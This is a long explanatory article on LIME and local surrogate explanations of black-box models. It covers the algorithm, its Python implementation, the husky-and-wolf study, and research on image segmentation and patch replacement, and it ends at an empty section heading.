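# LIME and local surrogate models as explanations of black-box predictions

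## Explaining one prediction by imitating the model nearby

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model without needing access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of one input, such as a sentence with some of its words deleted, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a much simpler model to those outputs. The simple model serves as the explanation. Researchers call it a surrogate because it stands in for the original model, and a local surrogate if it has to match the original only for inputs close to the one being explained.

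Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their opening example is a model that predicts from a patient's record that the patient has flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can use the list, along with what they already know about flu, to decide whether to believe the prediction.

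*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method's many variants, reports that 21,343 papers had cited the LIME paper as of 21 January 2025. Citations are only a rough measure of use, though, and in medicine, at least, researchers use a rival method, SHAP, more often. SHAP, introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the inputs with a formula from cooperative game theory. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) found SHAP in 21 of the 36 health studies it reviewed and LIME in about 11. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review, found 22 studies that used explanation methods, of which 21 used SHAP and one used LIME.

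### Black boxes and their outputs

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "flu" and "not flu". Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 for each class, which users read as a probability. For one photograph in the 2016 paper, Google's Inception image network gave "electric guitar" 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME explains one class at a time. If f is the model and x is the input being explained (the instance), then f(x) is the probability of the chosen class. The guitar photograph therefore has a separate explanation for each of its three leading classes. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

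People call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A deep neural network is usually a black box in the first sense. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will reoffend, as an example of the second, since its maker treats it as a trade secret. LIME works in both cases, as long as someone can feed inputs to the model and read the outputs as many times as they like. In what follows, "black box" means a model used only through its inputs and outputs.

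An explanation can cover one prediction or the whole model. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can follow its entire logic through to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when the person can understand only the reasons for one decision. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, lists LIME under the question of why a specific patient received a specific prediction. A researcher who wants to know which variables matter most to the model across all patients needs a different tool.

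The explanation describes the model. If a classifier has learned to treat sneezing as evidence of a broken leg, a good explanation will list sneezing as evidence. Researchers therefore distinguish accuracy, or agreement with the truth, from fidelity, or agreement with the black box. A surrogate with high fidelity also reproduces the black box's errors.

### Linear regression, weights and sparsity

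The surrogate in LIME is usually a linear model, about the simplest kind there is. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results:

g = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Suppose each x is 1 if a symptom is present and 0 if it is absent. A coefficient of 0.3 for headache then means that a headache adds 0.3 to the surrogate's output, whatever the other symptoms are. Linear regression chooses the coefficients from data. Its ordinary form, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between g's outputs and the observed values.

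Weighted least squares adds one thing. Each data point has a weight w, and the procedure multiplies the squared gap by that weight before summing:

minimise Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²

Here the zᵢ are the perturbed samples, which are altered copies of the instance. LIME gives more weight to samples that more closely resemble the instance. If the surrogate is off by 0.2 on two samples, one with weight 1 and the other with weight 0.1, the first adds 0.04 to the total and the second only 0.004. Fitting therefore favors accuracy on the first sample over accuracy on the second.

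In a sparse linear model, most coefficients are exactly zero. A text classifier may use tens of thousands of words, which is too many for anyone to take in. If the surrogate is limited to, say, ten non-zero coefficients, it becomes a list of ten words and their coefficients.

### Why a simple model can work near one point

A function that no straight line fits well overall may still be almost straight over a short range. For example, the best-fitting line for f(x) = x² between −3 and 3 is flat, at a height of 3. It suggests that x has no effect on the output, and it is wrong by 6 at either end. A line fitted only between 1.9 and 2.1 has a slope of 4 and is always off by less than 0.01. Around −2, the slope is −4. So x strongly affects the output in both places, but in opposite directions, and these effects cancel out in the line fitted to the full range.

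The same thing happens with many inputs, where the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A variable can matter much more or much less in one particular case than it does on average. LIME relies on the black box being close enough to linear around the instance for a handful of coefficients to describe it there. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that if the model bends sharply even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

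LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Interpretable" means that the explanation is simple and meaningful enough for its reader to understand. A linear model with hundreds of contributing features fails this test even though every coefficient can be inspected. A short list of features also fails if the features mean nothing to a person, as with the numerical codes that many language models use to represent words. The explanation may therefore have to use different inputs from those the black box uses. "Local" refers to local fidelity, which requires the surrogate to match the black box near the instance being explained. "Model-agnostic" means that the procedure makes no assumption about what kind of model the black box is, so a user can compare a neural network with a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), or explain a type of model that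 does not exist yet.

Global fidelity would have been preferable, since a surrogate that matches the black box everywhere also matches it near any given instance. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it up because they saw no way to combine it with readability when the model is complex. The only completely faithful description of a model is the model itself, so any description short enough to read must be wrong somewhere. Craven and Shavlik had extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996, and Baehrens and colleagues, in 2010, had approximated a whole classifier and then read off its slope at the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that a global approximation tends to be poor at the instance the user cares about. To help users judge a whole model, they instead proposed a procedure for choosing a few local explanations that together cover much of what the model does.

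### The husky and wolf experiment

LIME is useful in practice because it can reveal when a classifier scores well for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of this collection that would not help it classify any other text.

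To test whether explanations help people notice such a flaw, the team deliberately trained a flawed classifier. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, a linear model that outputs a probability, on these photographs, using values from an early layer of the Inception network as inputs. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

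The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the other two labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Next they saw the same ten images with LIME explanations, which show the patches of the image that counted towards the prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

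After the explanations, 3 of the 27 trusted the classifier, down from 10. The number who named snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

The flaw in the training data was deliberate, and only two of the ten predictions were wrong, but later accounts have misreported this. Guidotti and colleagues list the case among accidental artefacts in training data, and Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write that all ten predictions were incorrect.

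Because the researchers had planted the flaw, they knew what the classifier depended on and could tell a right answer from a merely plausible one. The result is decent evidence that LIME can help technically trained people find a flaw they had not heard about, when the flaw is visible in the picture.

The study had no comparison group, so it is harder to tell how much of the change came from LIME. The same students answered the same questions twice about the same ten images, and some might have spotted the snow on a second look without help, as twelve had on the first. *Two4Two* (2021), a paper on controlled experiments with explanations, cites the LIME study as an example of work that shows a method is feasible but does not compare it to a baseline.

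Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, supplied the missing comparison, though for other methods. They trained a similar biased classifier and divided 242 people into groups. One group saw only images and predictions. Another saw a sham explanation, a map of eye-catching regions computed without reference to the classifier, in case any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. Each remaining group saw explanations from one of six methods. Instead of reporting trust, participants predicted the classifier's output for new images with no explanation on the screen, which is a stricter test of whether they understood it. By the last of three rounds, the group without explanations was right 62.9% of the time and the sham group 61.4%. Three of the six methods did significantly better than no explanation over the experiment as a whole. In the last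 round, Grad-CAM, which uses the internals of a neural network, reached 84.1%, Occlusion 78.1% and SmoothGrad 78.0%. LIME was not among the six, but Occlusion is similar in that it covers patches of the image and records how the output changes. These results make it more likely that the students in 2016 learned something from the explanations themselves. However, none of the six methods helped participants predict how a standard network would label kit foxes and red foxes.

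The students in the 2016 study also judged only a bad classifier. Their trust was right to fall, but it would have fallen just the same if the explanations made people suspicious of every model. This is a real risk with some explanation methods. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods that compute importance from a network's gradients. It found that they tended to highlight a planted marker, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, even in models that did not rely on it.

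Adebayo and colleagues also studied how people respond to a planted flaw. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not" fit to recommend) to 5 ("definitely"), and warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. In the unwarned group, the median rating of a flawed classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three types of explanation tested, so people became more doubtful but did not reject it. In the warned group, only one method lowered the median to 2, and it requires the user to name the suspected concept beforehand. The study again did not test LIME. The students in the husky experiment had no warning either but did much better, probably because snow fills a large part of a photograph and the ten predictions they saw included two revealing mistakes.

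## The LIME algorithm step by step

LIME looks for a surrogate that matches the black box well near the instance and is still short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues state this as a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of the prediction for x, and "argmin" means the g that makes the expression after it smallest. G is the family of possible surrogates, such as all linear models or all decision trees. The function π_x defines what counts as near x by giving each perturbed sample a weight that decreases with its distance from x. The loss L measures how badly g matches f under those weights. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.

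The model f takes inputs such as pixels or raw text, while g takes a mask. The mask has one entry for each part of the instance, with 1 if the part stays and 0 if it is removed or replaced. A prime marks a mask, so z′ is a mask and z is the perturbed sample built from it. For example, if the parts of "the plot was not bad" are its words, the mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) stands for "the plot was bad". The instance's own mask, x′, is all ones.

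For a linear surrogate, the loss is the weighted least-squares sum, with π_x(z) as the weight and g evaluated on the mask:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω as a hard limit, although it could in principle trade a little accuracy for a little simplicity. They set it to zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity otherwise. With K = 10, g cannot use an eleventh word, however much it would improve the fit. They kept K constant across instances, but suggested that it could instead be as large as the reader can handle.

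### From masks to coefficients

LIME has access only to f's outputs, so it estimates the loss from N perturbed samples. For each sample, the published algorithm draws a random mask by choosing how many parts of the input to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choosing that many parts at random. It replaces the other parts with a substitute value, such as grey pixels, and queries f on the result.

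The sample also needs a weight, which comes from an exponential kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

For the distance D, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance (based on the angle between two vectors) for text and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls. A sample identical to the instance has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

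After N rounds, the algorithm has a table of N rows, each holding a mask, the black box's output and a weight. The remaining steps are ordinary regression on this table and don't query the black box again.

Finding the best K parts exactly would mean fitting a model to every possible set of K. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100, so the algorithm uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A large enough penalty forces all the coefficients to zero. As the penalty falls, coefficients become non-zero, usually one at a time, and the parts that improve the fit most tend to enter the model early. K-Lasso lowers the penalty until K parts have entered.

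The lasso penalty that selects the parts also pulls their coefficients towards zero, which makes those coefficients a poor explanation. The algorithm therefore keeps only the list of selected parts and fits their coefficients again by weighted least squares, without the penalty. The user sees the coefficients from this second fit.

### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier f outputs the probability that a review is positive, and the whole review is "not bad". Two words allow only four masks, few enough to query them all. The outputs of f below are invented, and the last column shows the resulting surrogate.

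| Text sent to f | Mask entry for "not" | Mask entry for "bad" | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Give all four samples the same weight and keep both words, so that there is nothing to select. The surrogate is g = a + b₁·not + b₂·bad, and least squares chooses a, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

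(0.8 − a − b₁ − b₂)² + (0.1 − a − b₂)² + (0.4 − a − b₁)² + (0.5 − a)²

Setting the derivative with respect to each unknown to zero gives three equations:

4a + 2b₁ + 2b₂ = 1.8

2a + 2b₁ + b₂ = 1.2

2a + b₁ + 2b₂ = 0.9

Their solution is a = 0.30, b₁ = 0.30 and b₂ = 0. There is a quicker way to find these values when every combination appears equally often with equal weight. Each word's coefficient is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" this is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. For "bad" it is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The intercept is the overall average, 0.45, minus half of each coefficient, or 0.45 − 0.15 − 0 = 0.30.

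The explanation is therefore "not: +0.30, bad: 0". For the full phrase, the surrogate predicts 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.60, but the model's output is 0.80. The surrogate adds a separate effect for each word, so it cannot represent "not" reversing "bad".

The intercept affects the weights. The 2016 paper defines the surrogate as g(z′) = w·z′, with no intercept, which forces the surrogate's prediction for an empty text to be 0. Without an intercept, the same four outputs give weights of 0.50 for "not" and 0.20 for "bad".

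### What the public code does differently

Most people who use LIME run the Python package that Ribeiro maintains, which differs from the published algorithm in several ways. The table compares the paper with the package's defaults, taken from the LIME documentation and the copy of the source code on uithub.

| Step | 2016 paper | Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 in a timing test, 15,000 in experiments | 5,000 for text and tables, 1,000 for images |
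| Image masks | random number of superpixels kept | separate coin flip for each superpixel |
| Distance | between instance and perturbed sample | between their masks |
| Weight | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/2σ²) |
| Selecting parts | Lasso | greedy selection up to 6 parts, largest coefficients above 6 |
| Final fit | least squares, no intercept | ridge regression with penalty 1, with intercept |

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. It shrinks the coefficients but does not set any to exactly zero, and it shrinks them less when there is more data. In the two-word example, a penalty of 1 multiplies the coefficient of "not" by S/(S + 1), where S is the sum of squared deviations of that word's mask entries from their average. With four samples, S is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the coefficient drops from 0.30 to 0.15. With 5,000 samples spread evenly over the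 four masks, S is 1,250 and the coefficient is 0.2998.

At the default sample sizes, the penalty hardly matters. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, ignore it in their analysis because 1,000 samples far outnumber the roughly 100 superpixels of a typical image. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, tested the effect of the penalty by explaining a linear black box over 100 runs with 5,000 samples each. Penalties of 0 and 1 gave practically the same coefficients, and a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank them. The penalty starts to matter at small kernel widths, because most samples then have weights close to zero and there is effectively much less data.

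The change to the selection step is larger. The default limit for text and tables is 10 parts, and at that setting the package uses ridge regression instead of Lasso. It fits the regression to all the parts with a very small penalty, keeps the 10 with the largest absolute coefficients, and refits. If the user asks for six parts or fewer, it starts from an empty model and repeatedly adds the part that most improves the fit. Lasso remains available as an option. For images the default limit is 100,000 parts, far more than the number of superpixels in a typical image, so every superpixel gets a coefficient.

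With a coin flip for each superpixel, nearly every perturbed image loses about half of its superpixels. If there are 100, between 40 and 60 are kept in about 96% of samples. The text code follows the paper more closely. It draws the number of words to remove uniformly, from one up to the whole text, so some samples are almost intact and others almost empty. For tables, the package derives the mask from the sampled ranges instead of drawing the mask first. As Garreau and von Luxburg describe it, the code splits each numerical column into four ranges, draws a range for each column and then a value within it, and sets the mask entry to 1 if the instance falls in the same range. The table explainer therefore needs training data, or at least summary statistics of it. According to the package's own tutorial on nbviewer, the explainer computes each numerical column's mean, standard deviation and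 quartiles.

Measuring distance between masks makes the weights cruder. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an image's weight then depends only on how many superpixels are hidden. Hiding one superpixel on a dog's face lowers a sample's weight as much as hiding one in the sky, even if the first change makes the picture unrecognisable and the second is barely visible.

The extra 2 in the package's kernel comes from a square root in the code. At distance σ, the package gives a weight of 0.61, while the paper's formula gives 0.37. The same kernel width therefore produces a neighbourhood about 1.4 times as wide in the package.

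Other implementations have their own defaults. The R version, documented in R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, measures distance in tabular data with Gower's formula, which handles numbers and categories together. Xplique, a separate Python library, uses a ridge penalty of 2. A description of an experiment with LIME is therefore incomplete unless it includes the package and its settings.

### One explanation for each class

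Each query returns the probabilities of all the classes, so LIME can explain another class by reusing the same masks and weights and replacing only the column of outputs. By default, the package's image explainer explains the five most probable classes from one set of 1,000 queries. The text and table explainers explain only class 1 by default, which is the second class because the numbering starts at 0. Users with more than two classes usually need to change this default, and they can request the most probable class or classes instead.

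With two classes, explaining the second adds no information. The two probabilities sum to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the second set of coefficients is the first with its signs reversed. With more classes, each part's coefficients sum to zero across all the classes, as long as all the surrogates use the same parts. A superpixel that counts towards "electric guitar" must therefore count against at least one other class.

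The package can also explain models that predict a quantity, such as a house price. The procedure is the same, and the coefficients are in the units of the prediction. The method treats classification as a special case in which the quantity is the class probability.

### Reading the output

For text, the output is a list of words with their coefficients, usually drawn as bars to the left and right of a line. The package's developers recommend reading the coefficients as changes in the prediction. In one of their examples, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Without those two words, the probability should be near 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

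Anyone who can query the model can test such a reading. Another tutorial from LIME's developers, on nbviewer, tests the coefficients for "Posting" and "Host", which together predict a shift of 0.27 towards Christianity when both words are removed. Removing them raised the forest's probability for Christianity from 0.414 to 0.684, a change of 0.27. One document and one pair of words are little evidence of how accurate such readings are in general, but the same check takes only two queries on any other prediction.

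For tabular data, each coefficient belongs to a range of a feature's values and compares being in that range with being in any other. Garreau and von Luxburg show LIME's output for a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston, where a low share of "lower status population" in the neighbourhood counts towards a higher price. The coefficient is not a slope, so it does not show what would happen if the share rose by one percentage point.

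For images, LIME normally highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. This display is easy to read, but it does not show how much the fifth superpixel matters compared with the first. It also leaves out superpixels that count against the class unless the user asks for them.

The package also returns the intercept, the surrogate's own prediction for the instance, and R², the share of the weighted variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users an estimate of this kind with the explanation, but the standard bar chart leaves out R².

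### The cost in queries

Each perturbed sample requires one query to the black box, and these queries usually take up most of the running time. The size of the black box's training set doesn't affect the running time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about 10 minutes. The LIME package's list of planned improvements describes the paper's image explanations as "too slow", which may be why the package uses only 1,000 samples for images by default.

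Hardware has improved since then, but the number of queries still matters when the black box is large or its owner charges for each call. Explaining 1,000 predictions of a text classifier at the default setting takes 5 million queries. Knab and colleagues list efficiency as one of the five main problems that variants of LIME try to solve, and they note that it conflicts with the others, since more samples generally make an explanation more stable.

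Short texts don't require random sampling. A text with 12 different words has 4,096 possible masks, so querying the model on all of them would take fewer calls than the default 5,000. An image with 100 superpixels has about 10³⁰ possible masks, and any practical number of samples covers almost none of them.

### Four choices left to the user

LIME is best understood as a procedure with four settings, none of which has a single correct value. One is how to divide the instance into parts, which limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of superpixels can explain this label, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

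The user also chooses how to draw the samples, and this choice can greatly change the explanation, as the two-word example shows. The calculation above used each of the four masks equally often, as coin flips would on average. The package's text code always removes at least one word, so the full phrase "not bad" would appear only once among its 5,000 samples. With the weights still equal, the coefficients would then be about −0.10 for "not" and −0.40 for "bad". For the same classifier and phrase, "not" would now count against a positive review and "bad" would be the more important word.

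Weights can partly compensate for a sampler that seldom draws points close to the instance. However, they depend on a distance and a kernel width, and the black box provides no basis for choosing either. The package lets users replace both, along with the kernel function.

The last choice is the family of surrogates, G. The objective allows decision trees or lists of rules as well as linear models, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested picking the family that fits the samples best. The package accepts other regression methods in place of ridge only if they produce one coefficient per part, so anyone who wants a tree has to write that step themselves.

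## Dividing an input into parts that can be switched off

LIME calculates a part's coefficient by comparing inputs that contain the part with inputs that have something else in its place, so the coefficient depends on the replacement as well as the part. Suppose a black box multiplies the brightness of an image patch by 2, and the patch has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Replacing the patch with black lowers the output by 1.2, replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the output by 0.2, and replacing it with white raises the output by 0.8. The patch can therefore count for or against the prediction depending on the replacement, and each result is correct for the replacement used.

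Researchers call the set of human-readable parts an interpretable representation. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, write that it "defines the question that the explanation answers", and complain that many people use the default parts without checking what they imply. The usual parts are patches for images, words for text and ranges of values for tables. For other kinds of data, the survey by Knab and colleagues describes variants of LIME that cut time series into stretches of time, and one that separates an audio recording into sources such as piano, vocals and drums.

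### Cutting up an image

LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. The Python package does this with an algorithm called quickshift unless the user picks another. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position (Garreau and Mardaoui). It estimates how crowded the space is around each point and links the point to its nearest neighbour in a more crowded spot. It then cuts every link longer than a distance set by the user, and each remaining cluster of linked pixels becomes a superpixel. The user doesn't set the number of superpixels.

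SLIC, a common alternative, starts from a chosen number of centres. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre in colour and position, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats these two steps until the patches barely change.

Neither algorithm uses information about what the picture shows. A dog's dark ear may end up in the same patch as the shadow behind it, while a patterned shirt may break into dozens of patches. LIME gives each patch one coefficient, so it cannot separate the ear's effect from the shadow's, and it spreads the shirt's effect over many small coefficients.

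Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured how much segmentation matters. They tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and formula on 1,000 photographs and three image networks. To score an explanation, they covered the pixels from least to most important, then from most to least important, and took the difference between the average class probabilities. With about 49 patches and 400 random samples, LIME's regression scored 24.1%, SHAP's scored 22.3%, and two formulas that average the outputs scored 22.9% each. The researchers concluded that the formula had little effect, while segmentation and smoothing had a significant one. Smoothing gives pixels near the edge of a patch a blend of the neighbouring scores. The formula did matter when there were few samples. With only 50, LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8% and the averages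 only to 16.0%, because a regression with about 50 unknowns needs far more than 50 data points.

### Segments that match objects

An obvious improvement is to use patches that match things people would recognise. Knab, Marton and Bartelt proposed DSEG-LIME in *Beyond Pixels* (2024). It gets its patches from Segment Anything (SAM), a large model trained to outline objects in any kind of photograph. SAM returns overlapping outlines. DSEG-LIME discards those smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, where a person's clothing, for example, sits below the person. It uses the top level of the tree as the patches and adds any leftover pixels to the nearest patch. LIME then runs as usual.

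A user who wants more detail can run a second round, which splits the most important segments into their sub-segments. For a picture of a horse-zebra cross that the network labelled "zebra", the first round highlighted the whole animal and the second highlighted zebra-like markings.

An experiment on 100 images compared DSEG-LIME with quickshift, SLIC and two other older methods, with the older methods set to produce about as many segments as SAM, roughly 21 per image. Each explanation had up to three segments. Removing those segments changed the predicted class in 72 images with DSEG-LIME and in 33 to 44 with the others. The difference is large, but DSEG-LIME's explanations were also bigger, with a size score of 0.17 against 0.12 to 0.15, and removing more of an image is more likely to change the predicted class.

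DSEG-LIME did less well on other tests. Keeping only the segments in the explanation preserved the predicted class in 77 images with DSEG-LIME and 79 with a method called Watershed. Another test removed segments one at a time, starting with the most important, which should make the model's confidence fall quickly. With standard LIME, DSEG-LIME scored 1.12 (lower is better), worse than SLIC (0.81) and Watershed (0.79), but it beat both when combined with three newer variants of LIME.

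In a user study, 87 participants ranked five explanations for each of 20 images and put DSEG-LIME, which uses SAM segments, first 60% of the time. Its average score was 4.16 out of 5, against 3.25 for the runner-up and 1.99 for quickshift. But people may like an explanation with a clean outline whether or not it describes the model correctly, and Knab, Marton and Bartelt warn that intuitive explanations may not reflect how the model works. SAM also fails on some images. It treated an entire picture of a hermit crab on sand as one segment, which left LIME with nothing to compare.

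### Superpixels on scanned documents

Documents are a hard case for superpixels because their meaning depends on text and layout. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a network to classify scanned pages and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift and SLIC with rectangular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. In the table, stability is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means every run ranked the parts in the same order. Insertion measures how quickly the class probability rises as the most important parts are added back to a blank page. Deletion measures how quickly it falls as those parts are removed from the original page.

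| Parts | Stability | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one part | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

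Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to parts that follow the structure of the document, but the number of parts seems to explain the stability figures better. The most stable explanations came from a plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the layout but has only 16 parts. Text boxes with a fine grid around them follow the layout but have many parts, and they gave less stable explanations than SLIC.

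The text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, but this comparison isn't quite even either, because LIME never switches off the rest of the page when the boxes are the only parts. Adding the rest of the page as one more part cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, so much of the boxes' advantage may come from always leaving the rest of the page on.

The strongest evidence for text boxes comes from a known flaw in the data. Many of these documents carry identification codes that differ by class, and earlier research had found that networks use them as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 pages, the text-box explanations ranked the code as the most important part on 15. SLIC put the code among its top five patches on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, because the code is small and SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding paper. These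 results show that a user of SLIC could easily overlook the shortcut, but they don't show how often SLIC finds a code that the text boxes miss, because the team chose the 15 pages on which the text boxes had worked.

### What to put in place of a patch

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so LIME switches off a patch by recolouring it. In the 2016 paper, LIME greyed these patches out. The Python package fills each one with its own average colour, unless the user specifies a single colour for all of them.

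If a patch looks much like its average colour, LIME can give it a coefficient near zero even when it matters to the prediction. Suppose a network recognises beaches by their blue sky. A patch of clear sky looks almost the same after LIME replaces it with its average blue, so the output hardly changes and the coefficient is close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this weakness from their formula for LIME's coefficients.

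Sokol and Flach show that replacing patches of an image with their average colour can hide little of the image. A network gave one photograph an 83% probability of being an Eskimo dog. The probability was still 77% when every patch but one was replaced with its average colour, compared with 9% when the same patches were made black. The averaged patches form a coarse version of the dog that keeps many of its edges.

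Sokol and Flach then tested eight ways of filling patches on 100 photographs, dividing each into between 5 and 40 patches and hiding more and more of them. The average colour changed the predictions least. Black, white, red, green, blue, pink and random colours all had similar, larger effects. The difference grew as the patches became smaller, since a small patch is usually close to one colour already. They therefore advise against the average colour, which is the package's default.

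However, a larger change in the output is not necessarily a better measurement. A photograph full of black patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be reacting to the patches. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) compared 11 replacement values on how much information they removed and how unusual the resulting images were for the network. None did well on both. Most were also not neutral, because the network confidently assigned a class to images that contained only the replacement. The study concerned tests that score explanations, but these tests alter images in the same way as LIME.

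Picard and colleagues also found that the ranking of explanation methods on the deletion test changed with the replacement value. This makes it harder to use such tests to decide which replacement is best, because a test that fills patches with black may give better scores to explanations that were also made with black.

Blurring the switched-off parts of an image is a milder change than greying them out. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that selected the parts of a photograph a network needed to recognise a spaniel. The network gave the spaniel a probability of 0.34 when the rest of the picture was grey and 0.93 when it was blurred. The comparison favours blur, because the method had used blur to select those parts. Even so, whether the selection looks sufficient depends on what surrounds it.

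### Filling the gap with a plausible picture

Inpainting models can fill a gap with whatever would plausibly be there, such as more grass where a dog was lying. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) turned to these models in *Inpainting Insights* after trying eight simple colour fills on a photograph of a band-aid. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important patch with any of them. In general, they write, such failures can happen because the fill resembles the original or because the outline of the patch gives away what was there.

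LILI runs LIME with an inpainting model called LaMa, which fills in the hidden patches of an image. At first, LaMa sometimes restored the object that a patch was meant to remove. When a patch covered three rose hips but left a few of their edge pixels visible, LaMa used those pixels to paint the rose hips back in. LILI therefore enlarges each hidden patch by a few pixels so that LaMa paints background instead.

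The resulting images are much closer to real photographs on one distance measure, where LILI scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for the average colour and 56.5 for an older inpainting model. The explanations improved less. The team cropped 100 images to the regions each explanation marked as important, then scored each crop by combining its size with the network's confidence in it. LILI averaged −1.82 at its best setting and standard LIME −1.63, where lower is better, but scores for individual images vary by much more than this difference. LILI was also slightly less stable over repeated runs (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement) and took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4.

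Part of the instability probably arises because the replacement for a patch is no longer fixed. LaMa fills a patch differently depending on which neighbouring patches are also missing. This can help when an object covers two patches, because the object disappears only if both are hidden, but it makes a single patch's coefficient harder to interpret.

More powerful image generators need even more computation. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Lindl and colleagues use one to remove or replace objects in drone images, but they consider it too computationally demanding to use at scale.

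### The sepia photograph

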